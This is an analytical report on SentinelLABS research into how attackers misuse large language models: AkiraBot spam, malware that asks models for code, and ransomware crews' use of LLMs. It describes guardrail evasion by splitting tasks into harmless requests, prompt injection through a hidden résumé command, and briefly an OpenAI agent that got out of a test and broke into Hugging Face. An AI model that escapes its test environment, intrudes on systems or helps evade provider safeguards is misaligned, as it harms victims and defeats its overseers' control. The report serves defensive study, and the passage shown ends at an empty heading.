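# SentinelLABS research on how attackers misuse large language models

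## SentinelLABS and its three assessments of AI misuse

SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its researchers take apart malicious software (malware), track the groups that use it and publish their findings on the company's website. The index of that work, *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence*, includes pieces on hacking around the Iran war and attacks on refrigeration systems in Europe, but nine of its twelve latest entries involve AI.

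Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text or code in response to written instructions. In 2025 SentinelLABS reported on AkiraBot, a spam operation that used an OpenAI model to write its messages, then on malware that calls an LLM while it runs, and then on ransomware crews, who lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. In 2026 it reported on break-ins that AI systems carried out with little human direction. Across these publications, the researchers have described what LLMs do for attackers in three different ways, which do not obviously agree.

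SentinelOne also hosts LABScon, an invitation-only annual conference where the lab presented its LLM malware research in September 2025. Its audience is made up of specialists, though SentinelOne selects who attends. According to LABScon's site, the 2026 event took place in Scottsdale, Arizona, and its sponsors included Cisco Talos, the research team of a competing vendor.

The Hacker News (2025) names the researchers behind the September 2025 report as Alex Delamotte, Vitaly Kamluk and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro presented the work on stage in *LABScon25 Replay*. Delamotte is a senior threat researcher whose recent work, according to her LABScon biography, focuses on cloud threats and malware that uses LLMs. Bernadett-Shapiro previously helped launch OpenAI's first programme for evaluating what its models can do in cyberattacks.

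SentinelOne, which employs the SentinelLABS researchers, sells protection against the threats they describe. The product menu on its weekly news digest, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2026), lists security products for laptops and servers, cloud systems and AI. The edition of 23 October 2026 covered two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, under a banner about how SentinelOne protects its customers from attacks that exploit them. The company has bought Prompt Security, according to a post in its archive, and calls itself "the leader in AI security" in its press material. It has also told customers that the shift to AI "plays directly to SentinelOne's strengths". *SentinelOne CEO's 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, telling the company's conference that the past year had "totally shattered" every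 assumption of security.

A company in that position benefits when its customers believe that AI has made attackers far more dangerous, which is a good reason to compare the lab's claims with those of other research teams. However, the lab's claims have not always favored its employer's interest. *LLMs & Ransomware*, which it published in December 2025, has "Not a Revolution" in its subtitle.

### The basic terms

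Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text. The one training objective, according to a SentinelOne primer, is to predict the next token (roughly, the next word or piece of a word). A prompt is the written instruction that a user sends to the model. Most users, including attackers, send their prompts to a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it.

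People usually type prompts into a chat window. Software sends them over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program make requests of another. It identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that belongs to one paying account. The provider can disable a key at any time, and any program that depends on that key then loses access to the model. This matters for malware because its developers have to put the key somewhere.

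Guardrails are a provider's measures for refusing or detecting harmful requests. They include training the model to decline, screening prompts automatically and watching accounts for signs of abuse. An attacker can avoid most of these measures by using a local model, which runs on their own machine, often through a free program called Ollama. No provider can see or block requests to a local model.

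An agent is a language model that has tools and a goal, and takes many steps without a person directing each one. The tools might be a command line, a web browser or a set of passwords. A harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results to the model.

VirusTotal, now part of Google, is a service where people upload suspicious files and researchers can search the archive. A YARA rule is a text or byte pattern used to search large collections of files. OpenAI's keys contain a recognisable identifier in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. Delamotte and her colleagues could therefore write a rule for that identifier and find files in VirusTotal that contained an OpenAI key.

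### Five uses of language models in attacks

The September 2025 report *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* distinguishes several meanings of "AI-powered attack". Paganini (2025) lists them in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*: lures that pose as AI tools, attacks on applications that contain an LLM, malware that an LLM wrote and a person then refined, LLMs used as a "hacking sidekick", and malware with an LLM built into its operation.

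A lure can exploit the public's interest in AI without involving a language model. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes malware called LAMEHUG that reached victims as an email attachment, under file names such as AI_image_generator_v0.95.exe. The sample Splunk examined generated pictures on request while a separate part of the program carried out the malicious work.

In the next group, the LLM is the target. Prompt injection means planting text in data so that a model takes it for instructions. Many companies now have a model read incoming documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in one of them. SentinelOne's *What is Indirect Prompt Injection?* gives the example of a résumé containing a hidden command. The recruiting system passes the text to its model, which cannot reliably tell the applicant's words from its operator's instructions and may carry out the command.

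Malware that an LLM helped to write is ordinary malware by the time it reaches a victim. It does not need the model once the programmer has the code, so closing the programmer's account afterwards does not affect it. One example is FunkSec, a ransomware program written partly with an LLM's help, which appears in Unit 42's survey *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another competitor of SentinelOne.

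The "sidekick" is the most ordinary use. A criminal asks a chatbot for a ransom note in the victim's own language, or for a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a file. SentinelLABS compares this with how marketing departments use the same tools. In another of its examples, a Russian speaker sorting through stolen files might not know that "Fatura" is Turkish for "invoice", but could use an LLM to identify it.

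The last group, LLM-enabled malware, sends prompts to a model during the attack and acts on the responses. LAMEHUG is in both this group and the lures, because its hidden component prompts a model for commands to run on the victim's computer. MalTerminal, which SentinelLABS discovered, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 for ransomware code. The September 2025 report and the first of the three assessments are mostly about this group. The second assessment covers the whole workflow of ransomware crews, where the use of LLMs as sidekicks matters most. The list of groups hardly covers agents.

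### Where the evidence comes from

In the December 2025 report, SentinelLABS acknowledged that the profession's understanding of how attackers use LLMs is "severely limited". It said that most of the information comes from periodic reports by LLM providers' intelligence teams, and more rarely from victims who find traces of an LLM after a break-in. It warned that a small number of cases is easy to overinterpret. Outside researchers can also use VirusTotal's archive and files that attackers leave exposed on the internet.

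Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of VirusTotal files and found more than 7,000 that contained API keys, with over 6,000 distinct keys among them. Paganini notes that most of these were harmless files with keys left in by mistake. Researchers can work out what a malicious file would do by reading its code and prompts, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone ever used it. The lab found no sign that MalTerminal had reached a real victim, and Delamotte's team thought it might be a proof of concept (software built to show that a technique works) or a tool for authorised security tests.

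Unit 42 reported that of 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, only 12 turned up on the customer machines that Palo Alto Networks monitors. The rest were overwhelmingly proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions. Twelve is a minimum, since the company cannot see machines that run other vendors' products. Searching for keys and prompts can find software that calls a model, but even a thorough search can miss phishing emails and programs that an LLM helped to write, because these need not contain either.

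Attackers sometimes leave their working files publicly accessible. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an agent had broken into its systems. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two public repositories that the agent had used as a drop point. It catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510 of them, including the source code of the agent's tools, the output of its commands and stolen files. Such files are among the most direct kinds of evidence, but they cover only what the intruder stored there. HiddenLayer's timestamps span between eight and nine hours, while the intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

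Much of the rest came from the victim's logs. Hugging Face staff used a record of more than 17,000 events to trace the intruder from a malicious dataset to stolen credentials and through the company's internal systems. They could also tell that the intruder was an agent, which seemed to run on a harness for security research, but they did not say whose it was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts how OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agent was its own and had got out of a test. A victim's logs record actions on its machines, but not the prompt or purpose behind them.

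Companies and a government institute disclosed four agent incidents that summer. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* (2026), apparently a repost of SentinelLABS's essay *The Model Is the Malware*, calls them a "small and biased sample" because every organisation involved logs heavily and had reason to examine how models behave. The lab's own tests of AI agents produced more than 23 billion tokens of logged activity. Most companies keep far fewer records, so they might be unable to identify an agent that had passed through their systems.

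The remaining source of evidence is the model providers, who hold the prompts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations, choose which data to steal, set the ransom and shape the demands. An outsider with one victim's logs could hardly have established all of this. But the public sees only what providers choose to publish. Anthropic did not say which language the ransom notes were in, so SentinelLABS had to infer that it was English because ransomware crews usually spare targets in Russia and neighbouring states.

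A provider can also see only what happens on its own service. Attackers already split malicious tasks into harmless-looking pieces, send them to several models and assemble the answers offline, so each provider sees only a fragment. When attackers run a model locally, no provider sees anything. SentinelLABS expects the most capable groups to move to local models, so the providers' evidence, which is the best available, may cover less capable groups better.

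### The three assessments

The first assessment, from September 2025, concerns LLM-enabled malware. Delamotte, Kamluk and Bernadett-Shapiro wrote, as quoted by The Hacker News, that building LLMs into malware marks a "qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft". Such malware generates its malicious logic as it runs, so defenders have no fixed code to recognise. They also described its use so far as "still limited and largely experimental".

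Three months later SentinelLABS called LLMs an "operational accelerator" for ransomware crews. It reported "measurable gains in speed, volume, and multilingual reach" but no step-change in tactics that AI alone had driven at scale. In the lab's view, the known cases are not enough evidence of a revolution in how attackers work.

The third assessment followed the agent incidents of July and August 2026. In the essay as Red Sky Alliance reproduces it, SentinelLABS argues that the malicious capability has moved from the code on a victim's machine to the system that writes the next piece of code when the last one fails. It says that, operationally, "the model is the malware". SentinelLABS uses the phrase to mean that the model has no motive, and it holds whoever deployed the model accountable.

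## AkiraBot: spam messages written by an OpenAI model

In April 2025, five months before the first of these assessments, SentinelLABS published *AkiraBot*, by Alex Delamotte and Jim Walter, which describes a much more ordinary use of LLMs. AkiraBot is a program that posted advertisements through the websites of small and medium-sized businesses. The advertisements offered search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making a site appear higher in search results. The sellers called their service Akira or ServiceWrap, and the researchers named the bot after the first of these names. The bot has no link to the ransomware group also called Akira.

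The bot filled in contact forms on business websites, without breaking into anything. Newer versions also wrote in live chat windows. The oldest copy is named Shopbot, probably because it targeted shops built with Shopify. Later copies also targeted sites made with GoDaddy, Wix and other website builders used by small firms.

404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the service a scam and gives its price as about $30 a month. SentinelLABS was more careful, calling it "low-quality" and "dubious". On the review site Trustpilot, the researchers found many similar five-star reviews of both brands, and a few one-star reviews from people who said the service was a scam or had spammed them. The five-star reviewers had typically posted one other review, between one and five days earlier. Delamotte and Walter suspected that the operator had generated some of these reviews,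 but could not be certain.

### How the bot wrote a message

The operator chose a list of target sites and set how many the bot should work on at once. For each site, the bot collected the page's text and stripped out the formatting code with BeautifulSoup, a free programming library. It also had a template, a generic outline of a sales message with blanks for the site's name and a keyword.

The bot then sent a prompt to gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, through the company's API. The prompt began the model's role with "You are a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages" and included instructions to fill in the blanks, taking the keyword from the site's text. The model returned a message that included a brief description of the business, and the bot posted it. A florist might receive an offer to bring in more wedding orders, while a garage might receive a message about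 drivers searching for brake repairs.

Earlier spam for the same services used fixed text. The researchers matched a comment left on a website in 2023 to wording in the bot's template file, and could find old messages with an ordinary Google search. A fixed message is easy to block because a filter can use one copy to reject all the others. This no longer works if a model words each message differently, because the copy that one site reports as spam does not match those sent to other sites.

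SentinelLABS concluded that the generated text "likely helps" the messages get past spam filters, but it did not report a test against any filter. Filters can also look at things other than wording, such as the domains (web addresses) in a message. Every advertisement had to lead the reader to the seller's website, whose domain the operator kept changing. The report lists 34 of the domains, which the researchers described as the easiest thing to block.

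### Why the requests looked harmless

Marketing messages are among the most common things businesses ask LLMs to write. AkiraBot's text was a marketing message, so its operator did not have to trick the model or hide the text's purpose. The message became spam when the bot posted it, outside OpenAI's service, to a large number of people who had not asked for it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit spam, and the company told SentinelLABS in 2025 that distributing its models' output as spam was against its rules. This rule is hard to enforce when the model is writing, because the same message could go to one willing customer or to 400,000 strangers. OpenAI said in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) that it filters spam out of its models' training data, but this does not solve the problem, because a model that can write a decent sales email can also write one for a spammer.

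OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. The company reported that its models had refused openly malicious requests in the hacking cases it investigated. The users in those cases generally asked for innocuous things and probably used the answers maliciously elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behavior rather than relying on judging each request separately.

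AkiraBot's traffic presumably formed a pattern, with nearly the same prompt repeated for many unrelated businesses. But a legitimate marketing agency's software could produce similar traffic, and OpenAI would have needed to know what happened to the messages afterwards to tell the two apart. SentinelLABS could see where the messages went because it had the bot's code and logs.

### What the logs record

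The bot recorded its progress in a file called submissions.csv. In the archives from January 2025, this file lists more than 80,000 different domains that the bot had successfully spammed. Separate files list 11,000 domains where it failed, including some from earlier runs. SentinelLABS also combined the submissions files from all the archives, removed duplicates and counted more than 420,000 domains that the bot had targeted.

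These figures give a success rate of 88% if 80,000 attempts succeeded and 11,000 failed, but 19% if the bot tried 420,000 sites and succeeded on 80,000.

Neither percentage is reliable. The 88% is accurate only if the bot logged every failure and the two lists cover the same runs, which SentinelLABS does not establish. A site where the bot failed once and later succeeded could also appear in both lists. The 19% comes from dividing the successes in one month's archives by the total from all the archives.

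It is also unclear whether the 420,000 figure counts every site targeted or only those spammed successfully. SentinelLABS described the total as sites "targeted", but it also wrote that failures went into separate files, which suggests that the submissions files list only successes. The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025) reports that the submissions files recorded both successful and failed attempts. If they recorded only successes, the number of successes could be far higher than 80,000. That would be consistent with SentinelLABS's summary, which gives the number as "at least 80,000".

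Even a logged success means little more than that the message appeared to go through. A filter could still have discarded it, or the site's owner could have deleted it unread. The logs also don't show who read the messages or who paid for the service. The headline of Dan Goodin's Ars Technica story, *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, therefore goes further than the logs can support.

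### What the messages cost

OpenAI launched gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. *LLM pricing calculator (updated)* (Willison, 2025) listed the same prices on 10 April 2025, the day after SentinelLABS published its report. The report does not give the length of the prompts or messages, so the following estimate assumes 1,000 input tokens for the prompt, template and site text, 200 output tokens (around 150 words) for the message, and one message for each of 420,000 sites.

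- Input: 420,000 × 1,000 = 420 million tokens, which cost $63.00.
- Output: 420,000 × 200 = 84 million tokens, which cost $50.40.

The total is about $113, or less than 0.03 cents per message. Four customers each paying $30 for one month would cover it. Even with ten times as much input, the job would still cost only about $680. OpenAI said at the launch that its price per token had fallen by 99% since text-davinci-003, a less capable model from 2022. At the older price, the same job would have cost about $11,000.

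The operator also had to pay for other services, such as those that disguised the source of the bot's traffic. It is less certain that the operator paid for the model. Futurism wrote that the people behind AkiraBot were "almost certainly paying" for access and asked OpenAI to confirm it. SentinelLABS did not say who owned the keys, and if they were stolen, the rightful owner would have been billed.

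### The shared keys and OpenAI's response

SentinelLABS found the bot in a collection of archives with names such as petar_bot, wixbot and shopbotpyv2. Every version contained one of two OpenAI keys. All of them used the same test sites and the same login for a proxy service, which relays internet traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. Some versions sent progress reports to the messaging service Telegram, and these shared a single account.

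The researchers took the shared proxy login as a sign that the same actor was behind every version. This is plausible, but anyone who copied or bought the tool would also have received its logins and keys, so the overlap is better evidence that the versions had a common origin than that one person ran them all. There is also slight evidence of a second computer. Most of the logs show the bot running under a Windows account called Administrator, but the GoDaddy archive includes one called Usuario, which is Spanish for "user".

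After SentinelLABS shared its findings, OpenAI said it had disabled "the API key involved", was still investigating and would disable any associated assets. SentinelLABS had found two embedded keys, but OpenAI mentioned only one in its statement. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had already disabled other assets, which OpenAI did not say there.

Goodin wrote that OpenAI revoked the spammers' account only after SentinelLABS contacted the company, and that the activity had gone unnoticed for four months. That roughly matches the time between September 2024 and the January 2025 logs. The bot's files have dates up to around the time of the April report, so the keys may have worked for longer.

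Disabling a key does not prevent the operator from opening another account and using a new key. The same prompt would work with another provider or a local model, because the task is easy. SentinelLABS expected the campaign to keep evolving, but there seems to be no public evidence that it stopped or resumed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1365* (2026), created ten months after the disclosure, lists four reports about the bot, all from 2025.

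### How much the language model added

Most of AkiraBot's engineering went into getting messages onto the sites. Many contact forms have a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs. The bot made its automated browser look like an ordinary visitor's, used outside CAPTCHA-solving services when that failed, and spread its traffic over many internet addresses.

*Understanding AkiraBot* (Kaye, 2025) describes a brief analysis of the bot by HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots. Kaye's team saw no evidence that AkiraBot used the LLM to solve CAPTCHAs, send web requests or avoid detection, or that AI had written the bot's code. The bot used the model only to write varied messages on the same theme, which Kaye considered a well-known and expected use.

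Kaye also judged the bot less sophisticated than many that the team regularly meets, whereas SentinelLABS called it sophisticated "compared to typical spam tools". Both can be right, because a company that specialises in bots will see plenty that are more advanced than a typical spam tool. HUMAN has an interest in telling customers, as Kaye does, that existing products can handle the threat. But the finding that the LLM played a limited role fits the code that SentinelLABS published, which calls OpenAI only to write the message.

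Walter's advice to site owners also concerned how the spam reached their sites. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites*, Walter told them not to rely on CAPTCHAs to filter spam and to add more complex challenges that require interaction. Such challenges would work just as well against a bot that posted the same message on every site.

The history of the operation matches what OpenAI found among the groups it banned, which were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI again reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The Akira sellers already had a service and a template for advertising it, and the LLM took over only the wording.

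The value of that step depends on what it is compared with. A small spam business could hardly have done the work by hand, since writing to 420,000 sites at one minute per message would take a person 7,000 hours. However, the sellers' realistic alternative was the fixed text they had used in 2023, which was free to reuse. Compared with that, the LLM added only the messages that a text-matching filter would otherwise have caught, and any customers who responded because the message seemed personal. Either number could be large or close to zero. Measuring them would require delivery and response rates for both kinds of message, sent to similar sites over the same period, which SentinelLABS's report does not include.

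## Malware that asks a language model for its code

The malware that SentinelLABS described in September 2025 gets part of its code from a language model while it runs. The lab based its first assessment, that LLM-enabled malware marks a "qualitative shift", on this behavior. AkiraBot also used a model, but to write messages, and its own code stayed the same from one website to the next.

### The case for a qualitative shift

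Security software has long relied on signatures, which are fixed patterns from malicious files, such as a distinctive run of bytes. An analyst examines one copy of the malware, picks out a pattern and sends it to customers, whose software blocks any file that contains it. This works because later victims usually receive much the same program as the first.

Attackers have disguised their code for decades, often by encrypting it differently in each copy. The original code is still in the file, though, and an analyst who removes the disguise can read it. LLM-enabled malware can instead carry a description of the task in ordinary language and a way to run whatever code the model returns. That code doesn't exist until the attack begins, so nobody can write a signature for it beforehand. A signature made after the first attack won't work either if the next victim gets different code.

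*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes prototype ransomware, built at New York University, that uses a language model at every stage of an attack: surveying the computer, finding valuable files, attacking them and writing the ransom note. The program runs the model's code in memory without saving it to disk, where a file scanner might find it. It then sends the results back to the model, which either confirms that the code worked or supplies corrections for another attempt. According to the paper, every run produces different code and a different note.

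Conventional malware can also behave differently on different machines, but only in ways its programmer planned. The prototype's model writes code to suit each infected machine. The team's examples were stealing files from a personal computer, encrypting them on a company server and destroying them on an industrial controller.

### How SentinelLABS searched for such malware

Developers of LLM-enabled malware usually put the prompts and an API key in the file itself. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro called this a fundamental flaw in much of the current malware of this kind. A signature can match the prompt, which stays the same even if the model's answer changes every time.

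The researchers began with the YARA search for keys, which found over 6,000 distinct keys in more than 7,000 files. That is little more than one file per key, roughly what one would expect if thousands of unconnected programmers had each left a key in their code by mistake. Most of the keys were left in this way, although Paganini reports that some belonged to real malware.

An API key is weak evidence that a program is malicious because it shows only that the program can call a model. A student's chatbot and ransomware may contain keys in the same format. Keys are more useful for linking files, such as the versions of AkiraBot.

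The second step was to search scripts and compiled programs for text structured like a prompt. A small LLM then scored each prompt for malicious intent. Unlike the key, a prompt describes what the developer wants the model to produce.

An analyst still has to check the files that the classifier flags. Suppose that 20 of 7,000 files are malicious, and that the classifier flags 95% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones. The analyst would have about 89 files to read instead of 7,000, but only 19 of them, about a fifth, would be malicious. These rates are invented for illustration, but any search for something rare has this problem.

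A prompt also can't show whether its author was a criminal. The search uncovered what SentinelLABS called "a multitude of offensive tools", but security testers also use such tools, with their clients' permission.

### MalTerminal

Through the prompt search, the researchers found MalTerminal, a Windows program, and several related Python scripts. MalTerminal's menu lets its operator choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's computer. The program then requests the code for that choice from GPT-4. The menu suggests that MalTerminal's developer expected a person to operate it, whereas the New York University team's prototype runs without an operator.

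MalTerminal sends its requests to an API address that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, according to The Hacker News. SentinelLABS inferred that the program was written before then, which would make it the earliest known LLM-enabled malware. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the program would have been written in the roughly eight months between those dates.

The inference is reasonable, but it depends on when the address stopped working. A deprecated service may keep working for a while after the company tells developers to stop using it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* says that the address was "killed off in late 2023". If so, the copy that SentinelLABS found could no longer obtain any code. If the address worked for longer, MalTerminal could be somewhat newer.

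eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* treats the program as a sign that adversaries are experimenting with such attacks "in real-world contexts". This goes too far, because SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had deployed it. In December 2025 SentinelLABS added that traces in MalTerminal "strongly suggested" a security researcher or company had developed it. The files found with it fit that explanation. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* lists two versions of a defensive tool, FalconShield, for analysing suspicious Python files.

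SentinelLABS nevertheless took MalTerminal as proof that ransomware crews can get past a provider's guardrails even to generate the ransomware itself. The malware shows that someone could do this with GPT-4, probably in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence that the guardrails on later models can be bypassed.

### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

LAMEHUG is better evidence that attackers want this kind of malware, because an espionage group used it. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, linked it to a phishing campaign in July 2025. SentinelLABS attributes it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

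According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), LAMEHUG got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download this model and run it privately, but LAMEHUG used it through Hugging Face's API, so it depended on an outside company, as MalTerminal depended on OpenAI.

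The security company ESET reported PromptLock as ransomware in August 2025, but it turned out to be the New York University prototype. The prototype shows that a model can direct much of a ransomware attack, though the experiment began with the attacker already inside the victim's computer. Raz and colleagues left out how the program would get onto the computer, spread to other machines and evade security software, and how the attacker would negotiate and collect the ransom.

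The team divided the attack into small tasks and worded each as a legitimate request, rather than using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. The model therefore never received the whole plan, but it still refused some requests to extract or destroy files. Such a refusal might stall a real attack, a risk that malware with ready-made code avoids.

Known cases remain rare. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, told Wired that LAMEHUG had seemed to signal a boom in AI-enabled malware. About a year later, according to TechSpot, Fetterman could find only around nine named families, some of them research prototypes. A new search tool then turned up about 20 more samples. That is a small number for a technique attackers had known about for a year, though it includes only what researchers could find.

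### Whether existing security tools detect it

The loss of signatures matters less if other tools can catch the same malware. Behavioral detection monitors what a program does, and ransomware has to open and overwrite many files, whoever or whatever wrote its code. Unit 42 had similarly argued in an earlier article that the techniques for compromising a system depend on that system's technology rather than the attacker's.

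Unit 42's August 2026 study appears to confirm this. Of its 405 samples, 12 appeared on customers' machines, and all 12 set off alerts. The company says it blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. None needed a new method of detection. Unit 42 concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

That conclusion fits malware written with a model's help, as most of the 12 files were. Eight belonged to the FunkSec ransomware family (the text counts seven variants, but the file list has eight, which brings the total to 12). Another posed as a recipe-finding application and turned up in more than 50 organisations. The remaining three were a backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer, a program that steals information, and a file that Unit 42 included because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. The study does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while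 it ran. Their malicious code was already in the files when they reached the victim, so ordinary tools could detect it.

The records from customers' machines also cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending a month before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG. Unit 42 searched for exact files by their hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), so it would have missed a copy with even one changed byte. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products whose success the study reports.

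Other researchers disagree about how much defenders can rely on PromptLock's behavior to detect it. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* recommends focusing on behavior. Dongaonkar, a researcher at the security company SonicWall, warns that both the code and the behavior may differ between infections, and advises looking for the program's exchanges with a model, including its network traffic to Ollama.

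Both may be right, since the difficulty of detection depends on what the attacker wants. A program can encrypt files in many different orders, but encrypting thousands of them is hard to hide. Espionage is easier to hide, because a program that lists some folders and copies a few documents may look like an administrator at work. Monitoring model traffic might help detect espionage, but Cyber Security News points out that malicious requests to a provider can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Telling them apart gets harder as more ordinary software calls a model.

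Unit 42's results are a good reason to doubt that LLM-enabled malware was common among its customers in early 2025, but only a weak reason to think that existing security tools would catch it. A proper test of those tools would run the same malware many times on protected machines and count how often they stopped it, which the study did not do.

### Whether providers can cut it off

When a provider disables a key, as OpenAI did with AkiraBot's, even copies of the malware already on victims' computers stop getting answers. But the provider first has to find out about the key, and an attack may be over by then. According to Cyber Security News, some samples also contained several keys, so that losing one would not stop them.

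Malware that uses a local model has no key to disable. Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because they expected a cloud provider to revoke their keys or suspend their accounts. Ransomware crews have shown interest in local models for similar reasons.

A local model removes the AI provider's control, but it still has to run somewhere. Many victims' computers could not run a capable one, and a download of many gigabytes might attract attention, so an attacker would more likely put the model on a server and have the malware contact it over the internet. Defenders could then block the server's address or ask the hosting company to shut it down, as they already do with conventional malware.

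Some malware avoids this problem by using AI tools the victim has already installed. SentinelLABS gives the example of QUIETVAULT, which Google researchers identified in August 2025. It uses the victim's AI command-line tools to search for cryptocurrency wallets and sensitive settings, then uploads what it finds to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. SentinelLABS describes this as abuse of locally hosted models, but a command-line tool installed on a computer can still send its prompts to a provider. The provider could then see the requests, but they would come from the victim's account.

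CLOSEDQUORUM is an implant, a program that stays on a compromised computer and carries out an attacker's orders. Implants usually get those orders from a command-and-control (C2) server that the attacker runs. Fetterman (2026) reports in *The Closed Quorum* that CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google. Each model votes on what to do next, and the implant carries out the action with the most votes. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to TechSpot, it can keep operating if one service is unavailable because it can query the others.

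This makes revocation harder, since four companies in three countries would have to act. Suppose each has a 70% chance of disabling its key within a week. If the companies acted independently, malware with one key would have a 30% chance of still working after that week, while malware with four would have a 76% chance of keeping at least one working key. They might not act independently, because an analyst who finds one copy can extract all its keys and report them on the same day.

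Fetterman worked out the voting system from the program's code and did not see it run from start to finish. The public version contained placeholder keys, and Talos has not confirmed that anyone used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. But Talos did connect the developer to posts about payment card fraud on criminal forums, so CLOSEDQUORUM is less likely than MalTerminal to be a researcher's experiment. Five weeks later, Raghuprasad (2026) reported in *NIK C2* that Talos had observed another AI-integrated C2 framework in the wild.

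CLOSEDQUORUM is weaker evidence for the argument about signatures. Its models choose from a limited set of actions, and the implant already contains a range of attack functions. An analyst can write signatures for code that ships with the program, even if nobody can predict the order in which the program will use it.

### What the search misses

SentinelLABS's key search cannot find malware that uses a local model without a key. It also misses programs that download a key after they start, because the file on VirusTotal doesn't contain one. The prompt search can catch both kinds if the prompt is in the file and readable. A developer can avoid that search too by encrypting the prompt or having the program download it.

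Talos has addressed part of this with CAIRN, the tool that found CLOSEDQUORUM. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 filters that search information about files without downloading them. Some look for prompts and the beginnings of API keys, much as SentinelLABS did. Another looks for the names of programs that run local models, such as Ollama. CAIRN also looks for providers' internet addresses, including in records of what a file did in a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing suspicious software. If a program fetched its key during such a test and then called OpenAI, the connection to OpenAI could reveal that it uses a language model.

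None of these methods works on a file that nobody has submitted for analysis. This limitation probably matters most for espionage, where attackers may send a program to only a few people and the victims may have good reasons not to upload it to a shared archive.

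## Whether language models make attackers faster or more capable

Ransomware crews do a lot of office work, such as writing to strangers, reading documents in foreign languages, working out what a company can afford and negotiating the ransom. In its December 2025 report, SentinelLABS found that crews used LLMs for these tasks in much the same way as ordinary companies do. It based its second assessment, that LLMs are an accelerator, largely on this finding.

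### The case for acceleration

Sorting stolen files is a good example. A crew may take far more documents than it can read, and has to find the few that would hurt the victim most. A Russian speaker might overlook an invoice because the file is named "Fatura" or "Rechnung". With an LLM, the same person can ask for every document about debts or trade secrets, whatever language it is in. Translation software could have helped years ago, but only after someone suspected that a file was worth translating.

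In the Claude Code extortion case that Anthropic (2025) disclosed, the extortionist seems to have given the model commands in Russian. SentinelLABS judged that a well-resourced ransomware group could have done each step of the campaign without AI, but that the automated version needed far fewer people.

Whether that counts as "faster" or "more capable" depends on the comparison. The extortionist did nothing that established crews weren't already doing, but may have done far more than the same person could have done without a model. SentinelLABS looked for new categories of attack, found none, and therefore denied that there had been a revolution. But it also reported that LLMs let people of low or middling skill put together working tools, and even systems for renting out ransomware. By the lab's own account, then, LLMs make some attackers more capable, though only of things that other attackers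 could already do.

SentinelLABS was also cautious because cybercrime was already changing before LLMs were widely available. Police pressure and sanctions had broken up the big ransomware gangs, and small, short-lived crews had taken their place. State-backed hackers had also begun to work alongside criminals. SentinelLABS thinks LLMs are speeding up these changes, but it would be a mistake to credit AI with all of them.

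Models had also produced few credible exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Soon after a flaw called React2Shell became public in December 2025, an exploit for it circulated and caused alarm. Researchers then found that an LLM had written it and that it did not work. SentinelLABS expected more of these false alarms. One failed exploit is weak evidence about how often models succeed, and this part of the report is now out of date. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw by themselves, according to the SentinelLABS essay that Red Sky Alliance reposted.

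### What attackers asked the models to do

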